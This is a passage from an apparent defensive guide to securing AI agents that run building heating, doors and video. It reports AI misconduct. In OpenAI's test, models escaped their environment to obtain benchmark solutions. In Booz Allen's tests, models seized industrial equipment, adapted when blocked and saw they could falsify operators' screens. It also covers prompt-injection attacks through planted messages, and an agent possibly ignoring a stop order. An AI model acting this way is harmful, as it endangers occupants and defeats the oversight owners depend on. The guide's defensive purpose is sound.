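The rules depend on labels that the developer or owner gives each tool. One label shows whether the tool acts on local data, an external service or the physical world. Others show whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive its operation is, whether its output is personal, and whether that output comes from a trusted source. For example, a tool that unlocks a front door acts on the physical world and is highly sensitive.

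Under one SEAgent rule, an agent that has read unverified text from an external source can't then use a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. For example, if an agent reads a web page and then tries to unlock a door, SEAgent blocks the command, even when the model has concluded that the user wants the door open.

In a second set of tests, an undefended agent carried out 22% of attacks intended to cause physical harm when the instructions were in a tool's output, and 80% when they were in a reference database. SEAgent stopped all of these attacks. It raised no false alarms on legitimate tasks that used one or two tools, but did on 5% of tasks that used three or more. Checking the rules took a few thousandths of a second.

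The perfect score depends on correct labels. Ji and colleagues used an AI model to suggest labels and had people correct them. Both false alarms occurred after the agent consulted Wikipedia, and the researchers suggest preventing them by labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would be a poor choice for an agent that controls equipment, since almost anyone can edit Wikipedia.

SEAgent's published rules would also need changes for use in a building. Its labels identify tools with physical effects, but the four rules in the tests rely on sensitivity instead. The rule about unverified text covers only external sources, so text on a sign wouldn't trigger it if the owner had labelled the camera as physical. The owner would need another rule to cover text from cameras, device names and alarm comments.

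SEAgent allows any action that no rule forbids. For equipment, the safer default is to refuse any action that no rule permits, as the office's policy gateway does. When a rule asks the user for approval, SEAgent also offers to allow the same pattern permanently, so one hurried click could let later harmful actions through without review. Administrators should remove the permanent option for doors and machinery.

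Strict rules can also block useful work. An owner might reasonably ask an agent to read a visitor's message and then let the visitor in, but SEAgent would block the second step if the message came from an unverified external source. The false alarm rate was probably low partly because few of the test tasks required an agent to act on outside text.

### Defences that still work when the model is fooled

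Reminders stop working once the model treats the planted text as its task. A separate classifier may still catch the attack, but attackers can try to fool it too. SecurityWeek reports that when attackers adapted to Gemini 2.0's defences, their success rate rose in 16 of 24 cases. Results from a fixed set of attacks, including SEAgent's 0% attack success rate, may therefore overstate the protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

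Fixed rules outside the model still work when hidden instructions change the model's behavior. These include mandatory access rules, the gateway's temperature range and the controller's own limits. Leaving out a tool altogether also works, since an agent with a read-only account can't change a setpoint, whatever instructions it reads.

Reading and commanding also stay separate if the reading agent can't pass free text to the commanding agent. In the office, one agent could read tenants' complaints and report only a room number from a list of 24 and either "too warm" or "too cold". An ordinary program would reject anything else. The heating agent would receive the report without seeing the tenant's words.

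If a message fooled the reading agent, the agent could report the wrong room or invent a complaint. The heating agent might then warm a room that was already comfortable, but the gateway would still stop it at 24 °C. However, the system can't handle an unexpected message, such as one about a leaking radiator, so the reading agent needs a third option that sends the original message to a person.

The same design can supply device names and alarms. The connector can replace each name with a fixed code and remove the comments before passing the data to the heating agent. Sensor readings can pass through as numbers, which can't contain instructions, although a false reading could still mislead the agent.

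A fixed format isn't enough when the value itself determines who gets access. CaMeL, another research system, plans all its steps from the user's request before it reads any outside text, so the text can't add a step. Ji and colleagues tested it with an owner who asked to give a daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. CaMeL followed the correct plan but took the ID from a planted message, so the attacker got access instead.

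Tracking where the ID came from could have prevented this. CaMeL writes its plan as code, and Christodorescu and colleagues say ordinary security methods can check how data flows through that code as well as the order of its steps. A door system could then require every ID to come from the owner's list of approved people, whatever a message says.

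## Recording and watching what an agent does

An agent can cause trouble without breaking any of its limits. If a misled heating agent warmed an empty floor every night, the only sign might be a larger gas bill. A record of the agent's actions lets someone discover the wasted heating and work out why it happened.

### What a useful record contains

Building management systems commonly record which account changed a setpoint, when, and to what value. This isn't enough to tell whether the agent acted on a real complaint, a faulty reading or planted text. To explain a change, an investigator needs to know which agent made it, who or what prompted it, what data the agent had, what command it sent, whether the policy gateway allowed the command, and what happened in the room.

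The table shows an invented record for the office agent, which warmed a meeting room after a tenant complained of the cold.

| | Record | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| **Request** | No. 31 of 17 November 2026, received at 10:01:40 | Request queue |
| **Agent** | Heating agent, identified by its own key; model version 12 | Policy gateway, using the registry |
| **Reason** | "Too cold" in room 3.12, reported at 10:00 from tenant message 881 | Program that checks complaint reports |
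| **Data the agent saw** | Room at 20.4 °C, setpoint at 21 °C, both read at 10:01 | Connector |
| **Command** | Set room 3.12 to 22 °C | Policy gateway |
| **Gateway's decision** | Allowed at 10:02:05 under rules version 14 | Policy gateway |
| **Controller's response** | Setpoint read back as 22 °C at 10:02:20 | Building management system |
| **Physical result** | 21.7 °C at 11:00 | Separate temperature sensor |

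Several components write the record of what an agent does, so a fault in one of them can't falsify all of it. When the physical result arrives an hour after the command, the system should add it as a new entry with the same request number instead of editing the original, because if software can edit old entries, an intruder can edit them too.

The agent can add its own explanation, but a model can give a plausible reason that isn't the real one. Booz Allen (2026), a US defence and technology contractor, deals with a similar problem in its Cyber Weapon Index, which ranks AI models by their hacking ability. The index scores what network traffic, system logs and intrusion sensors show a model did, not what the model says it achieved.

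The log should also include refused requests, since they may be the earliest sign that something is steering the agent. It should record everything the agent reads from a sensitive system, too. An agent that only searches video sends no commands to equipment, so without a record of its searches the owner could not tell what it had seen.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own log might erase evidence while tidying up files, as in the Australian agency's example of the agent that deleted firewall logs. An intruder who took over the agent could erase the evidence deliberately.

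The gateway, connector and building management system should therefore send their entries to a separate server on which the agent has no account. Their accounts on that server should let them add entries but not change or delete any. If each component numbers its entries, the server can raise an alarm when a number is missing or when entries stop arriving.

The server can also store a short code with each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous code. Anyone who changes an old entry then has to recalculate every later code. An intruder with full control of the server could do this, so the owner should regularly copy the latest code to another system.

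The clocks on all the components also need to match. If the gateway's clock is five minutes slow, the log could show a room warming before the agent asked for heat. Log entries should leave out passwords and tokens, because anyone who can read the log could use them.

Some owners may want an AI model to summarise the log. The log contains tenants' messages and device names, so instructions planted in them could mislead that model as well. The model should have no way to change equipment or suppress an alarm.

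### Checking commands against a separate sensor

A command log shows what the agent requested and what the controller reported back. If the controller is faulty or an intruder has altered it, the log can look normal while a room overheats. Booz Allen's *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* (2026) recounts how operators were given false readings by Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant.

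A separate sensor can expose this if it sends its readings to the log server without passing through the building management system. In the office, the server could raise an alarm when the two temperatures differ by more than 2 °C for half an hour. A smaller difference might only mean that one sensor is nearer the window.

Sensor readings can also reveal actions missing from the log. If a room gets much warmer and the log contains no command that would explain it, someone may have bypassed the gateway to reach the controller. A stuck valve or a sunny afternoon could also be the cause, so a technician would have to check.

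Separate sensors are probably not worth the cost in each of 24 meeting rooms, but they are worth it for a medicine store or a laboratory extractor. An airflow sensor on the extractor could confirm that the fan is running. A contact sensor on a door shows whether the door opened after an unlock command, or without one.

### Defining normal behaviour

Some alarms don't depend on a history of the agent's behavior. The heating agent has permission to change 24 setpoints, so a single attempt to change a laboratory fan is enough to trigger an alarm. The same applies if the agent's machine tries to contact a controller directly. Engineers can write these rules from the agent's registry entry before the agent starts work.

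Other alarms depend on a baseline, a description of what the agent usually does. A monitoring system can learn one by counting the agent's actions over several weeks. The learning period needs to include the conditions the agent will meet. Pogorelec reported that the tank-resetting agent from KTH trained on 14 days of network traffic, which may suit a small test network. Two weeks in October would be a poor baseline for a heating agent, because its behaviour in a January cold spell would look abnormal.

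The table lists some departures worth an alarm. The numbers are invented, and each case also has a possible innocent explanation.

| Departure | Example | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| **New device** | The heating agent tries to change a laboratory fan | An engineer renumbered the rooms |
| **Unusual hours** | Setpoints change at 03:00 | The agent is preheating before a very cold morning |
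| **Burst of commands** | All 24 setpoints change within a minute | Power has returned after a cut |
| **Repeated refusals** | The gateway refuses ten requests in an hour | The gateway's room list is out of date |
| **Bulk viewing** | An agent that usually opens ten short clips a day requests 60 hours of footage | A manager is investigating a theft |

For video, the system should count the cameras and hours of footage an agent accesses, as well as its requests. Agent DVR can return a camera's whole day as one timeline, so an agent could review a week of someone's movements in seven requests.

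If an intruder is already present when the system learns its baseline, it learns the intruder's activity as normal. Engineers should compare the baseline with the agent's intended work before switching on the alarms, and review the baseline after each model update.

### False alarms

Even an accurate monitoring system can produce mostly false alarms, because misuse is rare. Suppose it checks 10,000 agent actions a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000. Staff would receive ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If two real cases of misuse occurred that year and the system caught both, only one alarm in 1,826 would be genuine.

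The owner can reduce the number of alerts by sending minor departures from the agent's normal behavior to a daily summary and interrupting staff only when two occur together, such as a burst of commands at an unusual hour like 03:00. Someone has to read the summary, because an intruder who causes one departure at a time will appear only there. An attempt to access a door or a safety system should always interrupt someone.

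Giving the monitoring system maintenance schedules also helps. If a contractor is due to rebalance the ventilation on Tuesday, the system can label the extra commands as expected. It shouldn't hide them, because an intruder might choose the same day. Staff at the Polish heat and power plant initially blamed an attack on contractors who were working there.

### Log size and recorded video queries

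The office agent's sensor data takes little storage space. Reading 600 values every minute produces 864,000 readings a day. At 100 bytes each, that is about 86 megabytes a day, or 32 gigabytes a year. Pictures take far more space. If a video agent examined one 200-kilobyte frame a second from a single camera, storing those frames would take 720 megabytes an hour.

A log can record the camera, the time range and a code that identifies the exact footage an agent viewed, without copying the footage itself. After the video management system deletes the footage, the log still shows that the agent viewed it, but nobody can check what the agent saw. This loss is usually acceptable, because keeping copies in the log would defeat the rules on how long the organisation may keep footage.

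The questions people ask about video can be as sensitive as the footage. "When did Anna leave on Friday, and who was with her?" reveals something about Anna and about the person asking, and the agent's answer may reveal more. The GDPR covers a log of these questions and answers as well as the footage, so the organisation needs a reason to keep the log and a date for deleting it.

Leaving questions out of the log altogether would protect a guard who uses the agent to follow a former partner. A reasonable compromise is to keep the asker's identity, the cameras and the time range for a year or more, but delete the wording of questions and answers after perhaps 60 days unless an investigation needs them. Someone who doesn't search the footage should review the log, so that a security manager, for example, isn't the only check on their own searches.

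### The Littleton intrusion

Intruders spent most of 2023 inside the network of Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a small public utility in Massachusetts, where they collected data about operational technology. Dragos (2025), the security company that helped the utility remove them, identified them as a group that overlaps with Volt Typhoon, which the US government links to China.

The intrusion was discovered in November 2023, while the utility was installing Dragos's monitoring system. ITPro's *300 days under the radar* reports that the intruders had probably had access since February, for a total of more than 300 days. But WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon's Breach* (2025) puts the discovery before Thanksgiving (23 November), at most 295 days after the beginning of February. The larger figure may include the time it took to remove the intruders.

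The intruders described in SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* spent those 300 days in the utility's IT network, so the headline makes the intrusion sound closer to the power supply than it was. Dragos found their activity close to the operational technology but didn't report that they changed any equipment.

The utility was poorly placed to notice the intruders because it had limited visibility of its control networks, mixed office and control traffic on the same network, and had few specialists. The intruders moved between computers through network services that administrators also use. Dragos doesn't specify whether they had valid logins at Littleton, but CISA and other agencies warned in February 2024 that Volt Typhoon typically uses valid accounts and tools already present in a victim's network. The agencies said the group had kept its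 access to some victims for at least five years.

A valid account looks normal in a login record, so the useful evidence is what the account does next, such as connecting to a computer it has never needed before. After the installation, one of Littleton's engineers said that seeing which addresses should or shouldn't be communicating was "huge". His comment comes from Dragos's marketing material, but owners can make the same check with other products.

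The utility also changed the layout of its network to remove the intruders' advantages. Dragos says the stolen information included no sensitive customer data.

Littleton also shows why a baseline learned during installation can mislead. The intruders had been there for months when the monitoring system arrived, so their connections were part of the usual traffic. The case is also a reason to keep logs for a long time. With 90 days of logs, a utility in that position would have had records in late November going back only to late August, six months after the intruders probably arrived.

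### Booz Allen's laboratory tests

AI can make an intrusion much faster. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests on an isolated network in Chantilly, Virginia, that Booz Allen built to resemble a factory. Its layered zones contained hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm. The company told the AI models where the network's internal boundaries were but gave them no code, engineering documents or guidance about the equipment.

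The models achieved all eight objectives Booz Allen had set. One model started working inside the control zone just over 16 minutes after breaching the perimeter. In the last test, a model took administrative control of the robotic arm and moved it. The test rules required the models to wait for a person's approval before any physical action.

The 16-minute figure comes from a single run, so it doesn't establish a typical time. It is also measured from the breach of the perimeter, and a real attacker might need days or weeks to get that far. The models mostly relied on default passwords and the devices' normal protocols, and they would probably have needed longer at a site that had changed the default passwords. Booz Allen sells defences against AI attackers, which gives it an interest in alarming results.

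The network's firewalls, segmentation and security software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, and a local setting on the equipment once stopped a model from starting a motor remotely. But the models often found another way. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) also reports that they adapted when blocked. An alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it within minutes.

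One supervisory gateway in the test network had live, authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. A command sent through that gateway would have come from a system the controllers already trusted. The model also recognised that it could falsify what operators saw while sending commands. If it did, neither the operators' screens nor the gateway's own log would be reliable, and a separate sensor might be the only accurate source.

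There is less evidence from real attacks. Pogorelec also describes an intrusion that Dragos reported in May. The intruder used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to map the networks of several Mexican government organisations and identify a possible route to water-sector equipment. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the control systems.

AI can help patient intruders as well as fast ones. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) quotes a security specialist who says AI agents can already explore a network without necessarily triggering alerts. The security company Frenos tested ten models on planning attacks against industrial systems, and three produced complete plans in about 90% of attempts. The models used information Frenos supplied and didn't carry out the plans.

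### How quickly an owner has to notice

At Littleton, even a monthly review of which computers were communicating might have cut the intruders' stay from most of a year to a few weeks. But such a review would come too late to stop a 16-minute intrusion. An owner needs both slow, careful searches for quiet misuse and alarms that go off within minutes.

The second part is hard because the delays add up. If the log server collects entries every five minutes, checks them every five minutes, and a guard takes ten minutes to respond to an alarm, up to 20 minutes can pass before anyone acts. Getting approval can take longer. Booz Allen's *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* reports that a conventional security team took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to an incident commander's approval, while the simulated AI attacker took over the whole office network in six minutes. That research was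 for a Booz Allen product and didn't involve industrial equipment. If approval also took 45 minutes in the factory test, and the alert came as soon as the model breached the perimeter, approval would arrive about 29 minutes after the model had reached the control zone.

Many organisations may lack the monitoring needed to raise an alert. Booz Allen (2026) and the research company Market Connections surveyed more than 100 US federal officials in April 2026 and found that limited visibility of operational technology was among the obstacles to zero trust. The survey didn't measure how many control networks have monitoring, and because it covered only the federal government, it is weak evidence about private plants and buildings.

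An agent that the owner has installed starts much closer to the equipment than Booz Allen's models did. In the office, the program inside the control network collects requests once a minute, so a harmful command could reach the gateway within a minute of the agent reading planted text, faster than a person can respond. The owner should assume that the agent's first harmful commands will arrive before anyone notices, set its limits accordingly, and use alarms to keep the misuse short.

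How quickly an alarm must sound depends on the equipment. If medicines spoil after two hours outside their temperature range and staff need 45 minutes to respond, the alarm has to sound within 75 minutes of the temperature leaving that range. At the Bremanger dam, the valve was open for about four hours before anyone noticed, although a separate flow sensor with an alarm could have shown the change within minutes. With video, each clip is exposed as soon as the agent opens it, and an alarm can't undo that, so an alarm for bulk viewing should come with a fixed daily limit on how much footage the agent can retrieve.

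## Withdrawing access and returning equipment to a safe state

An alarm about the heating agent is useful only if someone can stop the agent. An administrator has to withdraw the agent's access to every system that accepts it, and an operator or engineer has to deal with the commands it has already sent. Withdrawing access alone may leave a valve open or a room heating all night.

### Pausing, reducing or removing access

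A pause blocks the agent's requests but leaves its identity and credentials in place, so the owner can undo it in seconds. In the office, one rule at the policy gateway would be enough. A pause suits an unexplained alarm, because staff are more willing to stop an agent if a mistaken stop causes little disruption. It should have a deadline of perhaps a week, after which the owner either restores the agent or removes it. Otherwise the agent's credentials may stay valid for years with nobody monitoring them.

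Restricting an agent to read-only access stops it from issuing commands but lets it keep reporting, which can help staff find a fault. This is a poor choice if an intruder or planted text may be steering the agent, because the agent can still leak what it reads. The restriction also changes almost nothing for an agent that searches video, since its work is mostly reading already.

Full removal deletes the agent's identity and revokes every credential it has used. It takes the longest, and is suitable when a key has been stolen, a contract has ended or nobody needs the agent any more.

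### What to cut, and in what order

The table gives an order for full removal. A pause needs only the first two steps.

| Step | What to do | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Commands** | Block the agent at the policy gateway and empty its request queue | The gateway refuses a harmless test command sent under the agent's identity |
| **2. Equipment** | Hand control to an operator or the ordinary controls, and release the values the agent wrote | Read the values back and compare them with a separate sensor |
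| **3. Agent and sub-agents** | Stop their processes, and delete any schedules or rules they created | No process is running, and the log shows no new requests |
| **4. Long-lived keys and refresh tokens** | Disable them at the authorization server | A request for a new token fails |
| **5. Access tokens** | Cancel them at the server and at each connector | Each connector refuses a saved copy of an old token |
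| **6. Open sessions and cached permissions** | Close the connections and clear the stored approvals | Live video stops, and shared links no longer open |
| **7. Accounts on devices** | Delete the agent's accounts and change any password it could read | The old password fails on every device |
| **8. Vendor's remote connection** | Disable it, and require the owner's approval to reconnect | The vendor tries to reconnect and can't |

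The gateway comes first in withdrawing access because one change there stops every command that passes through it. Keys come before tokens because an agent that still has its key can request a new token seconds after losing the old one. Device accounts come late because there may be hundreds of them, and some controllers have to restart before a new password takes effect.

Cancelling a token at the authorization server may not stop it from working. Many connectors check a token's signature and expiry time but not whether the server has cancelled it. They will accept a cancelled token until it expires unless the administrator also blocks it at the connector. A session can continue even after the token expires if the connector checked the token only when the session began.

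These steps might miss an access route the owner doesn't know about. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an OpenAI test in which AI models got out of their test environment and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, to obtain the solution to a benchmark. OpenAI had deliberately left its usual safeguards off, so the test is weak evidence of how an ordinary building agent would behave. But if an owner suspects that an agent has found another route, someone should disconnect its machine from the network before working through the table. Telling the agent to stop isn't enough, because it might not obey.

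### Commands that outlast the agent's access

Withdrawing access prevents new commands but doesn't undo old ones. If the heating agent sets a room to 24 °C and then loses its token, the controller keeps heating the room to 24 °C.

BACnet's 16 priority levels (level 1 is the highest) make this easy to overlook. Many BACnet values have a priority array, with one slot for each level, and the device uses the value in the highest-priority filled slot. A value stays in its slot until someone overwrites it or releases it by writing an empty value (a "null") at the same level.

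Suppose the agent writes 24 °C at level 12, overriding a night schedule that writes 18 °C at level 15. An administrator removes the agent at 18:00, and the room stays at 24 °C all night. A guard notices and sets 20 °C at level 8, which takes effect immediately. When the guard's override ends the next morning, the room starts heating to 24 °C again because the removed agent's value is still at level 12.

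An engineer has to read all 16 slots in the priority array, since the current temperature setting shows only the value in force. Reserving one level for the agent helps. If the agent shares level 8 with human operators, releasing its values could also cancel an operator's override, and the array doesn't normally show who wrote which value. Some BACnet values have no priority array. A new value replaces the old one, so staff need a log or a saved copy to know what to restore.

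An expiry time removes a leftover value automatically, but an ordinary BACnet write doesn't include one, so other software has to send the release when the time is up. If that software is the agent's connector, and an administrator deletes the connector's account before then, the release never arrives and a 30-minute override stays in place indefinitely. The timer should run in the controller or the building management system, and the administrator should release the values before deleting the account.

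### The Maroochy Shire sewage releases

The sewage system in Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, may have had leftover faults for months after an attack in 2000. The contractor Hunter Watertech had installed radio-controlled equipment at the council's 142 pumping stations. Abrams and Weiss recount in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* that the contractor's site supervisor resigned in December 1999 and that the council refused him a job the next month. He had equipment belonging to his former employer, and the pumping stations accepted commands from it.

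Pumps stopped when they should have been running, and alarms failed to reach the central computer. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), engineers confirmed on 16 March that a person was causing the faults, but they didn't know who. One engineer blocked the intruder, but only briefly. The council sent workers to run pumps by hand, but this wasn't enough, and a station overflowed on 26 March. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped during the attacks, reaching parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel.

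Police stopped the former supervisor's car on 23 April and found the equipment inside. A court sentenced him to two years in prison. Abrams and Weiss report that his appeal failed, but Queensland Judgments records that the appeal court set aside six of his convictions in May 2002 and left the sentence in place.

The sources also differ on when the trouble ended. Abrams and Weiss say the problems associated with the attack stopped with the arrest. Idaho National Laboratory says the number of faults didn't return to normal until October, because the system's problems had compounded. Both could be true if the intruder's commands stopped in April and engineers spent the next five months correcting their effects.

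Closing the supervisor's login when he resigned wouldn't have prevented the intrusion, because the pumping stations accepted commands from the equipment without checking who was using it. When a contractor leaves, an owner needs to account for every laptop, radio and gateway that can send commands, including any that an agent runs on. The intruder had also disabled alarms at four stations on his last night, so after removing an agent, engineers should compare both alarm settings and setpoints with an approved copy.

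The council spent A$176,000 on repairs, monitoring, clean-up and extra security. The contractor, which had installed a logging program during the attacks, spent more than A$500,000.

### Falling back to ordinary controls

Once the agent's values are removed, the equipment needs instructions from another source. CISA advises owners to make sure any process that uses AI can return to conventional automation or manual operation. It also advises them to set thresholds for switching back, such as a drop in the AI's performance, and to update existing safety and incident plans with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI.

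The right fallback depends on the equipment, as these invented examples show.

| Equipment | When the agent's commands stop | What takes over |
|---|---|---|
| **Meeting room heating** | Return to the normal schedule | Building management system |
| **Laboratory extractor** | Keep running at its normal speed | Its own controller, then laboratory staff |
| **Valve filling a tank** | Close | A level switch, then an operator |
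| **Outside door** | Stay locked from outside, but let people leave | Door controller, then a guard |

A fallback can become outdated while the agent is working well. If the heating agent has run the office for a year, the old schedule may still include a floor the company no longer rents, and nobody may have noticed. Someone has to keep the schedule up to date even though the agent normally overrides it.

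Manual operation also needs enough people. One facilities manager could set 24 rooms by hand in a morning, but Maroochy's workers couldn't keep up with pumps spread across a shire. Before relying on manual operation as a fallback, an owner should work out how many devices need attention at once and how long staff take to reach them.

### The objection that an abrupt stop is dangerous

Cutting an agent off suddenly could do more harm than letting it finish. Suppose an agent opens a valve to fill a tank and plans to close it ten minutes later. If an administrator cancels its access after five minutes, the valve stays open and the tank overflows.

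The objection is right about the danger, but a software crash or a broken network cable would have had the same effect. The plant was relying on the agent to send a second command, which might never have come. Before any agent gets permission to open the valve, the plant needs a level switch that closes it or a time limit in the controller. If engineers can't make equipment safe against the sudden loss of an agent, the agent shouldn't have write access to it.

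A gradual handover like the one at Google's data centres can be better for planned removals, even when there is a safe fallback. An operator can take over at the current value, move it slowly towards the normal setting and then remove the agent. In BACnet, the operator can take over by writing at a higher priority than the agent's, without waiting for anyone to cancel a token.

If an intruder or planted text is steering the agent, a handover that needs the agent's cooperation is unsafe, because the agent can issue more harmful commands while it lasts. Staff should instead block the agent's commands immediately and let an operator or the controller manage the transition. The plan should state who can order each kind of stop, so that nobody has to decide this during an emergency.

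### How long the agent's effects can last

An owner can calculate how long a faulty agent could keep affecting the office. Suppose monitoring takes 5 minutes to detect the fault and the manager takes 10 minutes to decide to remove the agent. The authorization server then refuses new tokens, but the agent may have received one a moment earlier that lasts 15 minutes. It could send its last command just before that token expires. If written values expire after 30 minutes, the last effect on a setpoint ends after:

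5 + 10 + 15 + 30 = 60 minutes

Cancelling the token immediately at both the server and the connectors removes the 15 minutes and cuts the total to 45 minutes. The table shows how other arrangements change the total.

| Arrangement | Last possible command | Last written value ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Token runs until it expires; values expire** | 30 minutes after the fault | 60 minutes |
| **Immediate token cancellation; values expire** | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |
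| **Immediate token cancellation; staff release all values at once** | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| **Immediate token cancellation; values never expire** | 15 minutes | No limit |
| **Permanent key that nobody disables; values expire** | No limit | No limit |
| **Permanent key that nobody disables; values never expire** | No limit | No limit |

A permanent key alone removes the limit, because the agent can keep renewing a value that would otherwise expire. Values that never expire also remove it, even if the owner fully cancels the agent's token.

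Pausing the agent automatically when the alarm sounds may save the most time. It removes both the 10-minute decision and the wait for the token to expire, so the last value would end after 35 minutes. False alarms would also pause the agent, which is acceptable in an office where the rooms return to their schedule.

These times apply to setpoints, but the room takes longer to cool. The gateway's limit of 1 °C an hour keeps the harm small here. A pump could do far more damage in 60 minutes, so its owner would need shorter times or stricter limits.

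Because values expire, the agent also has to renew any temperature setting that should stay in place. The gateway shouldn't count a renewal as a new change. If it did, an agent limited to four changes a day would use them all in about two hours.

### Colonial Pipeline's unused account

The calculation assumes that someone knows the credential exists. Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. In 2021, intruders entered its network through a remote-access account that the company no longer used but hadn't disabled. The account needed only a password, which investigators later found in a collection of leaked credentials, though they couldn't establish how the intruders had obtained it.

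On 7 May, an employee found a ransom note on a control room computer. Colonial shut down the whole pipeline within about an hour and didn't begin restarting it until 12 May. Drivers in the south-eastern states queued for petrol, and many filling stations ran out. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the US Justice Department recovered roughly half of it.

The intruders had attacked Colonial's business network, and the company reported no evidence that they had reached the pipeline's controls. It stopped the pipeline because it couldn't be sure they hadn't. A company that can quickly isolate its control network and confirm that the isolation worked may be able to keep equipment running while it investigates.

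Colonial's chief executive told a Senate committee that the company had since shut down the unused account and added protections. The US government issued its first mandatory cybersecurity requirements for pipelines.

Owners can forget an agent's account just as easily, particularly after a trial. The heating agent's access ends after three months unless the owner renews it. That rule would have closed an account like Colonial's even if everyone had forgotten it. Owners can also look for credentials that nobody has used recently. An agent that runs only in winter will look inactive in July, so its owner should pause it for the summer and leave a note explaining why.

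### The 24-hour rule for the electricity grid

*CIP-004-7*, a mandatory standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), requires grid operators to remove staff and contractors' remote access and unescorted physical access within 24 hours of their employment ending. This applies to systems that NERC classes as high-impact, and to medium-impact systems with certain outside network connections.

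Other deadlines are longer. If someone changes jobs, the operator has until the end of the day after it decides the person no longer needs the access. For high-impact systems, it has 30 days to remove a departing person's remaining individual accounts and change any shared passwords the person knew.

NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-004-8* (2024) explains that removing a person's remote and physical access should prevent them from getting in, so accounts on the devices can be dealt with later. Changing a password can require a restart or an outage, and many operators forbid outages in extreme heat or cold. An operator that documents such circumstances has until 10 days after they end to change the password.

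The 24-hour rule doesn't appear to cover software agents. It applies to an "individual" after a "termination action", and the remote access it covers is, by NERC's definition, initiated by a person. NERC's *Technical Rationale* (2022), which explains a draft revision of that definition, keeps the restriction to a person and excludes communication between systems. The reason it gives is that an automated process can't read a code from a security token and type it in.

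The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, or FERC (2026), approved the next version, CIP-004-8, in March, along with a revised definition of this remote access. The new version is due to take effect on 1 July 2028, but operators can adopt it earlier. Operators that use agents should check the final definition in NERC's glossary.

CIP-004 can still affect an agent indirectly. If the agent uses an employee's login, removing the employee's remote access could cut off the agent too. If it uses a shared password that a departing employee knew, the operator has to change the password. The standard also requires operators to check at least every 15 months that user accounts have the correct privileges, which may reveal an agent's account.

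Another standard, CIP-005, comes closer to covering a vendor's agent. *CIP-005-7 R2 & R3* (Ferris, 2025), a presentation for grid companies in Texas, counts connections by a vendor's "user or system" as remote connections. Operators must be able to identify and disable active vendor sessions. For some supporting systems, they must also be able to end connections that a vendor starts and control whether the vendor can reconnect. These requirements give operators the means to cut off a vendor's agent, but the presentation gives no deadline for doing so.

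Even where the 24-hour rule applies, companies miss the deadline when nobody tells them that a person has left. In *Enforcement Explained*, Hattery describes cases from ReliabilityFirst, a regional body that enforces the standards. Some vendors took months to report dismissing an employee, even when the contract required prompt notice. Hattery suggests that companies get an updated staff list from vendors every day and review unused access every week. Vendors could also send a daily list of their active agents.

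Twenty-four hours is far too long to take to withdraw access from an agent that can move equipment. The reason for allowing 30 days on device accounts may not apply to such an agent either. A former employee outside the building needs remote access to reach a controller, but an agent may already be running inside the control network, where an old device password would still work.

NERC's description of what revocation must achieve is more useful than its deadlines. After revocation, access must be impossible with credentials "assigned to or known by" the person. For an agent, those include every password it could have read, even those nobody meant to give it.

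### Australia's rules for retiring agents

In June, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced an addition to its technical standard for AI, under which authorised staff can pause or stop an agent if risks emerge. The rules bind government agencies, but a private owner could use them as a starting point.

Planning for shutdown begins before the agent runs. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Design* requires agencies to set minimum technical requirements for kill switches and to connect each switch to an operational control. It also calls for fail-safes such as automatic rollbacks. Automatic rollbacks need care on physical equipment because the earlier setting may no longer be safe. If a tank has filled since the agent changed a valve, returning the valve to its old position could make the tank overflow.

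The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 40* requires an agency to define what it is shutting down and study the effects on its work before retiring a system. The study must identify any alternatives needed to keep services running. In a building, the agency would check at this point that the old heating schedule still works.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Decommission* tells agencies to stop each agent's processes securely, retire its data and memory, and remove or reuse its tools, logs and other resources. Because the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 41* also requires agencies to preserve records related to the AI system, including those from its retirement, an agency should copy the agent's logs to a separate archive before clearing its machine.

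An agent's memory needs to be handled as carefully as its passwords. The heating agent's notes might contain a floor plan or the hours when the building is empty. If the owner gives those notes to a replacement agent, they could also include planted instructions that misled the old one.

The Digital Transformation Agency warns that retiring agents too slowly can leave access in place and allow unintended activity. But its additions for agents don't list tokens, keys, accounts on other systems or values left in controllers. An agency would need to add these to its own plan. Otherwise, it could stop the heating agent's process and wipe its memory but leave its key working and a meeting room set to 24 °C.

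## Testing the limits before widening access

Before the heating agent changes any real temperatures, the owner needs evidence that its limits work and that staff can stop it. The safest way to get this evidence is to start where mistakes can't affect the building and widen the agent's access only after it passes each stage. ASD's ACSC recommends this kind of phased deployment, with continuous evaluation to decide when to expand access and when to reduce it after a failure.

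### Five stages of testing

CISA advises operators to test first on infrastructure built for testing, then on more realistic equipment that isn't in production, and only then on the live system. The table applies this order to the office and divides live testing into three stages. The thresholds are invented. An owner should set real ones before testing begins, because it is easy to excuse a failure afterwards.

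| Stage | What the owner must see before the next stage | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Simulation** | The agent handles ordinary days and simulated faults, and no forbidden command gets through | A forbidden command gets through: fix the limit and repeat the stage |
| **2. Spare hardware** | A real controller rejects bad values and returns to its schedule when the connection drops | The controller behaves differently from the simulated one: correct the simulation and return to stage 1 |
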